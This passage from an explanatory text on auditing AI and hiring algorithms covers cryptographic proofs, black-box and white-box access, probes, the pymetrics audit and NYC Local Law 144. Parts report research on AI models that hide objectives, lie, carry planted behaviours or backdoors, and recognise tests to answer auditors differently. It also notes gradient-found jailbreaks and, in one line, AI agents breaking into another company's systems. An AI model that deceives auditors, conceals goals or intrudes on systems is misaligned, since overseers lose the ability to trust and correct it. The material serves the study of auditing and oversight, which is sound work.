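The researchers assumed that the provider answers auditors as it answers ordinary users. Auditopus therefore protects an audit from dishonest auditors but not from a system that recognises tests. Queries from many hospitals or employers may be harder to recognise than queries from one regulator, but the experiment did not test this because it used stored answers from models that the researchers ran themselves. They also assumed that dishonest auditors do not work together.

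### Proving that a decision followed a fixed rule

The safeguards so far work by looking for mismatches. Kroll and colleagues propose that operators design systems that can prove there is no mismatch. Their goal is procedural regularity, which means that the operator makes every decision under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently. It has four parts:

- The operator uses the same rule for every decision.
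- It fixes and records the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect.
- Someone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controls any random choices.

The last part matters if, say, 40 applicants tie for 10 interviews and the agency draws lots by computer. The agency could keep drawing until its favourites won, and the result would look as legitimate as any other. To prevent this, it can calculate the draw from a single starting number, called a seed, which combines a number the agency fixed earlier with one from a trusted outsider. An overseer can then redo the calculation and check that it gives the same winners.

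#### Fixing the rule with a commitment

The agency may want to keep its exact rule secret so that applicants don't game it. A cryptographic commitment lets it fix the rule without publishing it, much like putting the rule in a sealed envelope:

1. Before applications open, the agency puts its program and settings in a file.
2. A computer combines the file with a secret random number, called the opening key, and calculates a short string from them. This string is the commitment.
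3. The agency publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
4. If a court later orders it to reveal the rule, the agency hands over the file and the opening key. The court repeats the calculation and checks that it gets the published string.

Nobody can work out the rule from the commitment, because a random number was used to make it. Without that number, an applicant could try likely pass marks one by one and see which produced the published string. The agency can't swap the rule either, because finding another file and random number that give the same string would take an infeasible amount of computing.

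A commitment alone does not show that the agency used the rule. The agency could also refuse to open the commitment, or claim to have lost the key. A court could then assume the worst, but the applicant still wouldn't know how the agency had made the decision.

#### Proving that the agency used the rule

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend holds one in each hand, hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who sees colour can always say whether the friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, that person could only guess, and would have a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be almost certain that the colours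 differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

Mathematical versions of this idea work for computer programs. For each applicant, the agency publishes three commitments:

- A, to the scoring rule, which is the same for everyone
- B, to the information from this applicant's CV
- C, to the decision.

The agency then publishes a proof that applying the rule in A to the information in B gives the decision in C. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule, the CV or the decision. The agency can give the applicant the opening keys for B and C, so she can confirm that it used her real CV and that C matches her letter. Because A is the same for all applicants, she also knows that the agency applied the same rule to everyone whose decision has a valid proof.

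#### Why consistency is not fairness

The agency could do all this with its career-break rule, and every proof would be valid, but the nine-point gap between men and women would remain. It could even commit to a rule that subtracts points from women and prove that it applied the rule to every woman. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not guarantee that a rule is good policy.

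Zero-knowledge proofs can establish some facts about the rule's content, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if her sex had been different. As with proofs about code, somebody first has to define the property exactly.

The proofs also don't cover facts outside the program. If the program misreads a date on a CV, the agency can still prove that it correctly applied its rule to the wrong date. If an employee rejects someone by hand, there may be no proof, so an overseer needs to check that every applicant has one.

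#### How practical the proofs are

The points system does so little arithmetic that proving each decision should take little computing. Neural networks are harder because the proof has to cover every calculation, and a large language model performs billions for each word. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Proof methods have probably become faster since then, but a proof still takes far more computing than the answer. That might be acceptable for a few disputed decisions, but not for every reply from a popular chatbot.

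Commitments take much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, because a computer can calculate one by reading the weights file once. The agency could publish a new commitment whenever it updates its network, and also commit to each applicant's data and result. An auditor working in confidence could then choose 150 decisions at random, open those commitments and rerun the network. The auditor would have the same 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch if 2% of decisions came from another system. The public would have to trust the auditor, whereas anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof.

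## Deciding whether to look inside the model

An auditor who can freely query the staffing agency's neural network and has confirmed that it is the one in use may still want its weights and activations. Getting them takes time and usually involves a dispute over trade secrets, so it helps to know what they would add to the audit.

Casper and colleagues think looking inside the model would add a great deal to an audit. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms from their inputs and outputs, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She called all five of their paper's objections to black-box access wrong, although she accepted three as true and denied only that they mattered.

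| Objection to input-output testing | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and must guess which ones matter | Use all the past decisions available, which show how the system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study the system's parts separately | True, but an audit decides whether something is going wrong, not where |
| Results depend on the chosen inputs, and a system can pass simple discrimination tests despite biased reasoning | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a battery of tests |
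| Explanations worked out from inputs and outputs are often unreliable | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so test for harm |
| Tests give little help with fixing a problem | True, but an auditor who also does repairs has a conflict of interest |

### Fairness audits of past decisions

O'Neil has the better argument about which inputs to use when auditing a hiring program. If the agency supplies all of last year's 2,000 decisions, the auditor doesn't have to guess which CVs matter, and the historical gap has no sampling error. The agency also can't pass by recognising the test, because to change the result it would have to treat real applicants differently or falsify its records.

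But an outsider who can only send queries doesn't have those records. O'Neil gets them from companies that cooperate or through regulators that insist on them. Casper and colleagues would probably class much of this material as outside-the-box access, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Past decisions also can't cover a system nobody has used yet, or a rule no past applicant triggered.

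Her view that an audit should establish harm and leave the cause to others suits many but not all audits. Discrimination law may allow a gap if the employer can justify the criterion behind it, so a court's expert has to find the criterion. Even then, the expert may not need to inspect the network's weights, since test CVs with longer career breaks can show whether the network penalises such breaks.

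A biased system can pass a simple test. As the matched pairs of CVs showed, unequal treatment in both directions can leave a fairness gap of zero. Paired tests reveal this, so it is a reason to run several kinds of test, not to look inside the network. A reply under the post adds that every system needs constant monitoring because things change in weird ways. That is good advice for a hiring program, which makes many decisions whose effects soon become visible, but it is less useful where a single failure could be a disaster.

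O'Neil dismisses explanations too quickly. The AI Act gives people such as rejected applicants a right to an explanation, and somebody has to check that it is true. An auditor can often check by changing the input cited in the rejection letter, as with the missing forklift licence.

She is right that an auditor who sells repairs would gain from finding only problems it can fix. But someone still has to check whether a repair worked. Casper and colleagues point out that after black-box testing, the main way to repair a model is to train it on the examples it failed, which can leave the underlying fault in place. Checking a fresh sample of the agency's real decisions would probably expose any fault that remained.

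### Models with no fixed set of inputs

Past decisions are a much weaker guide to a general-purpose language model. The form with 20 yes-or-no fields had about a million possible combinations, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^20 = 10^80 possible 20-word prompts. Old conversations show how the model responded to past users, but not how it will respond to a new kind of user or to an attacker looking for the one prompt that works.

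Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone planted during training. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for jailbreaks. The gradients show which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards the forbidden answer, so a computer can improve the prompt step by step. The result may be a string of gibberish that no human tester would think of typing.

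An auditor without access to a model's weights can still benefit from a search that uses weights. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, came from running such a search on a model with public weights and then trying the resulting prompt on the closed model. If the prompt works, the auditor has found a real flaw, but if it fails, the auditor has learned little, because a search on the closed model itself might have succeeded.

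Studying a system's parts separately also matters more. A chatbot may consist of a model that would answer a dangerous question and a filter that blocks the answer. From outside, it looks the same as a chatbot whose model refuses. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, or if another company runs the model without the filter. Fine-tuning can expose a similar weakness. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

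Tests are weakest as evidence that a behaviour never occurs. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model doesn't pander to its users' politics. Casper and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier could do this, that would be strong evidence, because the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently. But when a classifier fails, the auditor can't easily tell whether the information is absent or the classifier wasn't good enough. A successful classifier wouldn't prove pandering either, because the model might represent the user's politics without using them.

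### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

A classifier of this kind is called a probe. In general, a probe is a small model that an auditor trains on cases with known answers, so that it can judge new cases from whatever information about the audited system is available. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used probes to measure what access to a model's internals is worth compared with other things an auditor might ask for. They varied three resources together:

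- access, which starts with the model's answer alone, then adds the raw score or word probabilities behind it, and then adds hidden layers (the stages of activations between input and output), beginning with the one nearest the output
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts
- computing power, which they measured by the number of weights in the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices. The main charts show the best of the 64 runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the probes usually perform. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with full access and few queries, the auditor can trade one resource for the other.

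#### Fairness gaps

In this task, the probe estimated the gap between a network's average predictions for two groups. The researchers scored it by mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of its errors. If three networks have true gaps of 10, 4 and 20 percentage points and the probe estimates 12, 3 and 17, the errors are 2, 1 and 3 points, and the MAE is 2 points, or 0.02.

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, adjusting the training so that some had large gaps and others hardly any. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these, using 4 to 100 queries for each. For probes with at least 10,000 weights, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, and helped most when the auditor had many queries but a small probe. With 100 queries and a large probe, the classifier's answers alone were enough to estimate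 the gap accurately.

This makes sense because a fairness gap is by definition a property of outputs. An auditor can also estimate it without a probe by comparing the two groups' rates. If both rates are near 50%, the estimate will be off by an average of about eight percentage points after 100 queries and 0.8 after 10,000.

The exact figures may not carry over to real systems. Each classifier had fewer than 900 weights and five inputs, one of which was the person's group. The largest probes had about 200,000 weights, whereas a probe used to audit a language model would be far smaller than the model. The data were also synthetic, and an auditor of the agency would not have 1,155 similar networks with known gaps to learn from.

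#### Substituted answers

An operator under audit might reply to an awkward query with the network's real answer to a different one. For example, the auditor submits a woman's CV, the network rejects it, and the operator reports the network's answer to a man's similar CV. To imitate this, Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and used the probe to distinguish honest answers from substitutes. They made the substitutes hard to spot by taking each one from the nearest input with the opposite answer and a similarly confident score.

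They scored the probe by AUROC, another name for the AUC that Hartmann and colleagues used for BAFA. Here it measures how often the probe gives a randomly chosen substitute a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer.

With only the yes-or-no answers, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, the score for guessing, however many queries the auditor had, because an invitation contains no information about the CV that led to it. Averaged over the amounts of data and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier.

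Even with these gains, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, so full access still left many substitutes undetected. Part of the difficulty may come from the experiment's design, because the probe was tested on classifiers it was not trained on, and two separately trained networks can use the same position in a layer for different things. On the other hand, the first layer of these classifiers computes 32 values from five inputs, so it probably preserves more about the input than the layers of a realistic system would.

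Goyal and colleagues argue that a dishonest developer would find it harder to fake many layers of activations than to flip an answer. An auditor who has the weights file can prevent such faking more simply by running the query without the developer's help.

#### Lies

The lie-detection task used real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Their replies about whether various statements were true came from an existing collection of transcripts. Some prompts included instructions to answer truthfully, and others included instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

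| Transcripts for training the probe | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts therefore worked better than 3,000 transcripts alone. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a developer could refuse access to the rest without much effect on this audit's results.

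Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Probes using the reply text alone reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model on which extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access rule that suits one model may therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as when a model denied knowledge to a user with harmful intentions, changed its answer under similar pressure, or made false claims about itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. For answers changed under pressure, the AUROC was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing.

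More transcripts often made the new lies slightly harder to detect, and more access had the same effect for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor who tested such a probe only on the kind of lie used in training would report, very wrongly, that it detected lies almost perfectly.

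#### Asking for more than access

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together. Their example is the only outside investigation after OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report. They could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it.

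### Anthropic's auditing game

An auditor who suspects that a language model has an undisclosed aim may not know what to look for, whereas a fairness auditor knows what to measure. In 2025 Anthropic used a game to test how well auditors handle this problem. One team trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, which was to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Auditors who had not been told the objective then tried to find it.

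*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues describe the team that failed as limited to API access, and contrast it with a team that had the weights and the training data. Because the failed team lacked both, the comparison doesn't show whether looking inside the model made the difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes success largely to samples of the training data. Four teams are also too few to separate the effects of access from those of skill and luck.

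Anthropic later had AI agents play the game, because agents can start afresh as often as the researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. When the researchers ran many at once and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which turn activations into something a person can read, were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse elsewhere.

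In 2026 Anthropic tried the game with a new interpretability tool, a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with the tool did better than agents without it and could win without the training data. This is better evidence for looking inside the model than the original game provided, because access to the training data can't explain the success.

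### Interpretability tools compared with questioning

Other comparisons have favoured questioning, especially with techniques such as prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply so that it has to continue from there. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested ways of extracting secrets from models that researchers had trained to keep them. Interpretability tools did better than ordinary questioning, but prefilling did better than the tools when auditors asked about the secret directly. The tools worked poorly on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without the secret ever appearing in its activations.

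#### Searching for hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

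| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools need no access to activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user, and in user sampling, it writes the user's next message. Both can reveal things the model has learned not to mention in its replies. All three tools worked only because a second language model generated many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat.

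Steering adds a pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Some internal tools helped on easier targets. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession, success averaged 46.9% with five internal tools and 40.2% with chat alone. With stronger training against confession, the internal tools lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 points. Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea of training on documents from the auditing game, and the game's use of that method may partly explain why interpretability looked so useful there.

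Even when an internal tool clearly helps, a method that takes fewer resources may work better. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into labelled features, and in 15 with automated prefilling.

Some new methods combine internal access with questioning. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model so that it reports behaviours it has learned. The auditor needs to be able to modify the model to add the adapter, and then asks the model about its behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a success rate of 59% on the same 56 models, compared with 44% for the best of the other internal tools. The 59% is barely above the 58% that automated text completion reached in Sheshadri and colleagues' own runs.

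#### When the model's stated reasons are false

Whether questioning a model works depends on whether its answers are true. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled this in 720 small language models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some to give a false one, and others learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

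| Evidence added to the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

*Percentage of further decisions that the auditor predicted correctly.*

Asking the model for its reasons was the best method when the reasons were true and slightly harmful when they were false. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each piece of information contributed to the answer, helped in every case. Circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of the model's calculation, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that the unsuccessful tools mostly showed which information the model had received, not which information decided the answer.

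These models resemble the agency's hiring network more than a chatbot does, but the auditor had very little data. Relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points when the auditor had only three decisions and explanations were absent or false. The advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew, so an auditor with 2,000 past decisions would probably gain much less from it.

#### Behaviours that nobody planted

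A weakness of most of these experiments is that researchers planted the behaviour by training a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviour that had arisen by itself. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it; when the investigators renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

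The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI auditor to predict whether a change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. Three interpretability tools, including natural language autoencoders, gave no improvement over reading the conversation. This was true for auditors built on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a weak auditor probably doesn't explain the result. The tools usually showed both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that the feature caused the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned this link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

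*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also says that current tools give auditing agents no clear gains, but it relies on the same work by Karvonen and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

The result applies only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change them, because doing so comes close to running the experiment whose result the auditor was supposed to predict. Changing activations did reduce bias in the hiring study described earlier, where researchers neutralised the patterns for race and sex. Karvonen and colleagues also tested only behaviours that somebody could explain by editing the prompt, and an auditor has least need of internal tools for those.

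#### Finding an unknown demographic bias

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested tools on a problem closer to a fairness audit. They trained medical models to each have one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor received ten answers that displayed the bias, then questioned the model, with or without internal tools, to work out what was wrong.

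All three internal tools helped uncover the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the age bias harder to find. Questioning alone worked best on models whose written reasoning often mentioned the bias. An auditor who already suspects a racial bias can skip this search and submit the same case notes with only the patient's race changed. Internal tools are more useful when nobody has thought of the right attribute to test, and the auditor can then use paired tests to check whatever the tools find.

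## Combining the findings and judging an audit report

Suppose two applicants send the staffing agency nearly identical CVs and only one gets an interview. Kroll and colleagues give three possible reasons for such a difference. A programmer may have written a special rule that applies to only one applicant, such as the school bonus. The CVs may belong in different categories, for example if only one applicant has a forklift licence. Or the decision rule may be very sensitive to small changes, such as a career break of thirteen months instead of twelve. The test alone gives the auditor little idea which reason is right, but it narrows down which code to read.

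### Moving between tests and code

In the earlier comparison with the published points table, six people had got interviews with fewer than 50 points, and all six had attended the agency's own school. The auditor therefore looks for every place where the code uses the applicant's school, and finds a line that adds 20 points if the school is on a list of three in the configuration. The auditor submits a CV for an applicant from each listed school and one for an applicant from an unlisted school. Two of the listed schools get the bonus, but the third doesn't because its name is misspelled in the list.

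The past decisions had pointed to one school and the code had pointed to three, and only the new tests showed that the bonus works for two. If the code uses an applicant's school only for the bonus, one CV from each school is enough to show how the bonus works for all of that school's graduates, for the same reason that 24 CVs were enough for the published rules. The auditor can then search the agency's records for graduates of the two schools and count how many would have missed an interview without the bonus.

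This sometimes works for learned models too. A neural network can respond to any difference in its inputs, but the code that prepares those inputs may remove some differences first. Rotterdam's software reduced some of the caseworkers' written remarks to a yes or no. An auditor who had confirmed this in the code could test one remark and know that any other remark in the same field would give the same score.

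### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics is one of the few companies that have let outsiders examine their hiring software and publish the results. The start-up, founded in 2013, screens job applicants with twelve computer games. To build a model for a particular job, it has 50 to 100 of the employer's best staff play the games. The model learns to pick out applicants who play like them.

Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a separate group of past players who have stated their sex and ethnicity. The company said it released only models that met the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* describes how Wilson, Mislove and colleagues checked this claim in summer 2020. They had the documentation, the source code, examples of the code as staff had used it for seven clients, and the full data for one of those clients.

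| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code test for bias as the documentation describes? | Read the code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use sex or ethnicity as inputs? | Checked the training data and code | No, only the later bias test uses them |
| Could a client trick pymetrics into releasing a biased model? | Invented training data, for example with too many white men | Every attempt produced either no model or one that passed the bias test |
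| Could an employee release a biased model? | Studied the code and the review procedure | The code would allow it, but a second employee has to review each model |
| Does the treatment of missing data hide bias? | Compared seven ways of filling the gaps | It made no substantial difference to the bias test |

On the fourth question, the auditors relied on human checks rather than code. An employee must complete a checklist of more than 100 questions before a colleague reviews the model. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a later paper on the same audit, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues add that the live system doesn't repeat the bias test on models that staff upload. They judged that the review offered reasonable protection, since two employees would have to conspire to release a biased model on purpose.

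The auditors needed both code and data for the last question. The code replaced a missing game result with the median for all players. In the data, Black players tended to have more missing results, so this practice affected them more. To test this method, the auditors took 8,120 players with complete results, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values and filled the gaps in seven ways. The median was the worst at reproducing the original data.

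But when they repeated the bias test with the gaps filled in the other six ways, the client's model still met the four-fifths rule at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile. An auditor who had stopped after finding the difference in missing data would have reported a problem that hardly affected the result.

#### What the audit left out

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of limits. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule, the choice of groups, or the lack of tests for combined groups such as Black women. The last exclusion matters. Suppose 100 people from each of these groups apply:

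| | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50 | 60 |
| Black | 60 | 40 |

Men's overall rate is 55% and women's is 50%, a ratio of 0.91. The rates for white and Black applicants are also 55% and 50%. Yet Black women's rate is two-thirds of the highest rate. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in combined groups, but regulators didn't recognise them. They add that choosing a less accurate model to meet an unrecognised standard could have led to legal disputes.

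The auditors also didn't examine whether the games predict job performance. A model that accepted people at random would do very well on the four-fifths rule. The client's model distinguished the client's best staff from other players better than chance, with an AUC of 0.72, but this doesn't show that applicants who play like those staff will be good at the job.

The auditors assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith. The company chose the examples of completed work, and the auditors watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the process matched. Watching a demonstration provides weaker evidence than comparing the installed program with the supplied code.

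The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that weak audits can give false assurance. It distinguishes audits, which apply an outside standard, from less rigorous assessments of whether a company meets its own goals. One such assessment suggested that Google's privacy programme complied perfectly, although courts had ruled against several Google services during the same period. The pymetrics audit falls between the two categories, because the company chose the claim but regulators created the four-fifths rule.

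#### Who paid, and who wrote it up

pymetrics paid for the audit. Wilson and colleagues accepted the money because they thought that a norm of unpaid audits would exclude many capable auditors and exploit graduate students. They took several precautions:

- The money went to Northeastern University as a grant, and all of it arrived before the auditors delivered their findings.
- The auditors didn't tell pymetrics which tests they would run.
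- They could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix a problem.
- The lead auditor's web page, *Algorithm Audits*, provides the contract, work plan and budget.

These precautions meant that pymetrics couldn't withhold payment over a bad result. They do less to protect auditors from a subtler pressure, because companies may still avoid hiring those known for harsh findings.

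Four of the later paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics, though a footnote says they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The paper says the auditors found no alternative model that outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance". But their original report describes one that was clearly fairer at the 80th percentile, though it recognised fewer of the client's best staff (68% instead of 75%). The two accounts agree only if the paper means that no model was better overall. Readers judging an audit should therefore look for the full report as well as the published summary.

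### A checklist for readers

| What to look for | Risk if it is missing | The pymetrics audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Readers take "passed" to mean "fair" | The standard process produces models that meet the four-fifths rule |
| Access | Readers can't tell whether "white-box" includes code | Code, documentation and one client's data |
| Version and dates | The system may have changed | Standard version, summer 2020 |
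| Population | The people tested may differ from real applicants | Past players who gave their sex and ethnicity |
| Sample size | A small test can miss a large gap | 10,786 players in the main bias test |
| Uncertainty | A measured ratio of 0.82 may really be 0.70 | No margins of error for the selection ratios |
| Refusals and exclusions | An untested question looks like a clean result | Combined groups and other fairness measures, among others |
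| Who paid | Readers can't judge the pressure on the auditor | pymetrics, through a university grant |
| Redactions | The missing pages may describe a weakness | The section on model training |

The population was a concern in this case because the players who answered the questions about sex and ethnicity, more than 75% of the total, might have differed from those who didn't. pymetrics had studied about 40,000 applicants at four clients and found no sign that particular groups were less willing to answer. This is reassuring, although the company did the study itself. It also says it retests models on real applicants after release, but the auditors didn't check this.

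Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards" to standardise how auditors report their work. According to Goyal and colleagues, a card would include the level and type of access. For example, the investigators of OpenAI's agents could state at the top of their card that they could not query the main model.

Readers should also check how much of the decision process the audit covered. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that reviewers need records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to the effects of its decisions, because problems often start outside the model. For example, pymetrics' clients may filter applicants again after the games. If women pass each of two stages at 85% of men's rate, both stages satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, which is below 0.8.

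#### Reports on AI incidents

When an AI system has already caused harm, investigators have to work out what happened from whatever evidence is left. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, proposed a process for this in August. It has four phases: collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting. In their example, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. Three investigators could reach different conclusions about the same incident:

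| Investigator | Evidence | What the investigator can report |
|---|---|---|
| Company that made the model | Weights, training data and training process | A detailed account of the cause |
| Financial firm | Logs, prompts, stored documents and records of the assistant's actions | A partial reconstruction and probable causes |
| Outside regulator | Inputs and outputs | Findings about behaviour, with low confidence |

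Dehghantanha and Homayoun include training data in "white-box" access, but Casper and colleagues do not, so an audit report should list the materials the auditors could access. The low rating for outside regulators makes sense for questions about causes, but not for measuring a fairness gap.

The process is for investigations after an incident, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat auditing as a separate field. But auditors can use the process's rule of first copying whatever is likely to disappear soonest, such as temporary logs.

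### Local Law 144: published ratios without an explanation

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tools were audited for bias within the past year. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner of the agency that enforces the law, testified that employers must also publish information about the audit.

For tools that select applicants, the published figures are each group's selection rate and the ratio of that rate to the highest group's rate. For tools that score applicants, the share of each group that scores above the median replaces the selection rate. The groups include combinations of sex and race, which the pymetrics audit left out. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply.

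These figures show how a tool treated each group in the data the auditor used. They don't show why rates differ, whether the employer could justify the difference, or who was qualified. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only unequal outcomes by race and gender. A tool that rejected every disabled applicant could therefore have perfect ratios.

A ratio based on the median score can also hide a gap at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the top 10%, who include 12% of the men and 8% of the women, the ratio for interviews is 0.67.

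Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of these audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of real applicants' results. At least one audit used randomly generated scores, which can't be used to assess how the tool treats people.

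Missing data was an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a ratio by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. For example, suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, and there are another 100 applicants whose sex is unknown. The published ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90. If the unknown applicants were all women, the true ratio would depend on how many of them the tool selected:

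lowest ratio = (90 ÷ 300) ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

highest ratio = (190 ÷ 300) ÷ 0.50 ≈ 1.27.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.80, though Gerchick and colleagues say this worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Yet one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

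#### Enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the other companies didn't necessarily break it.

The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17.

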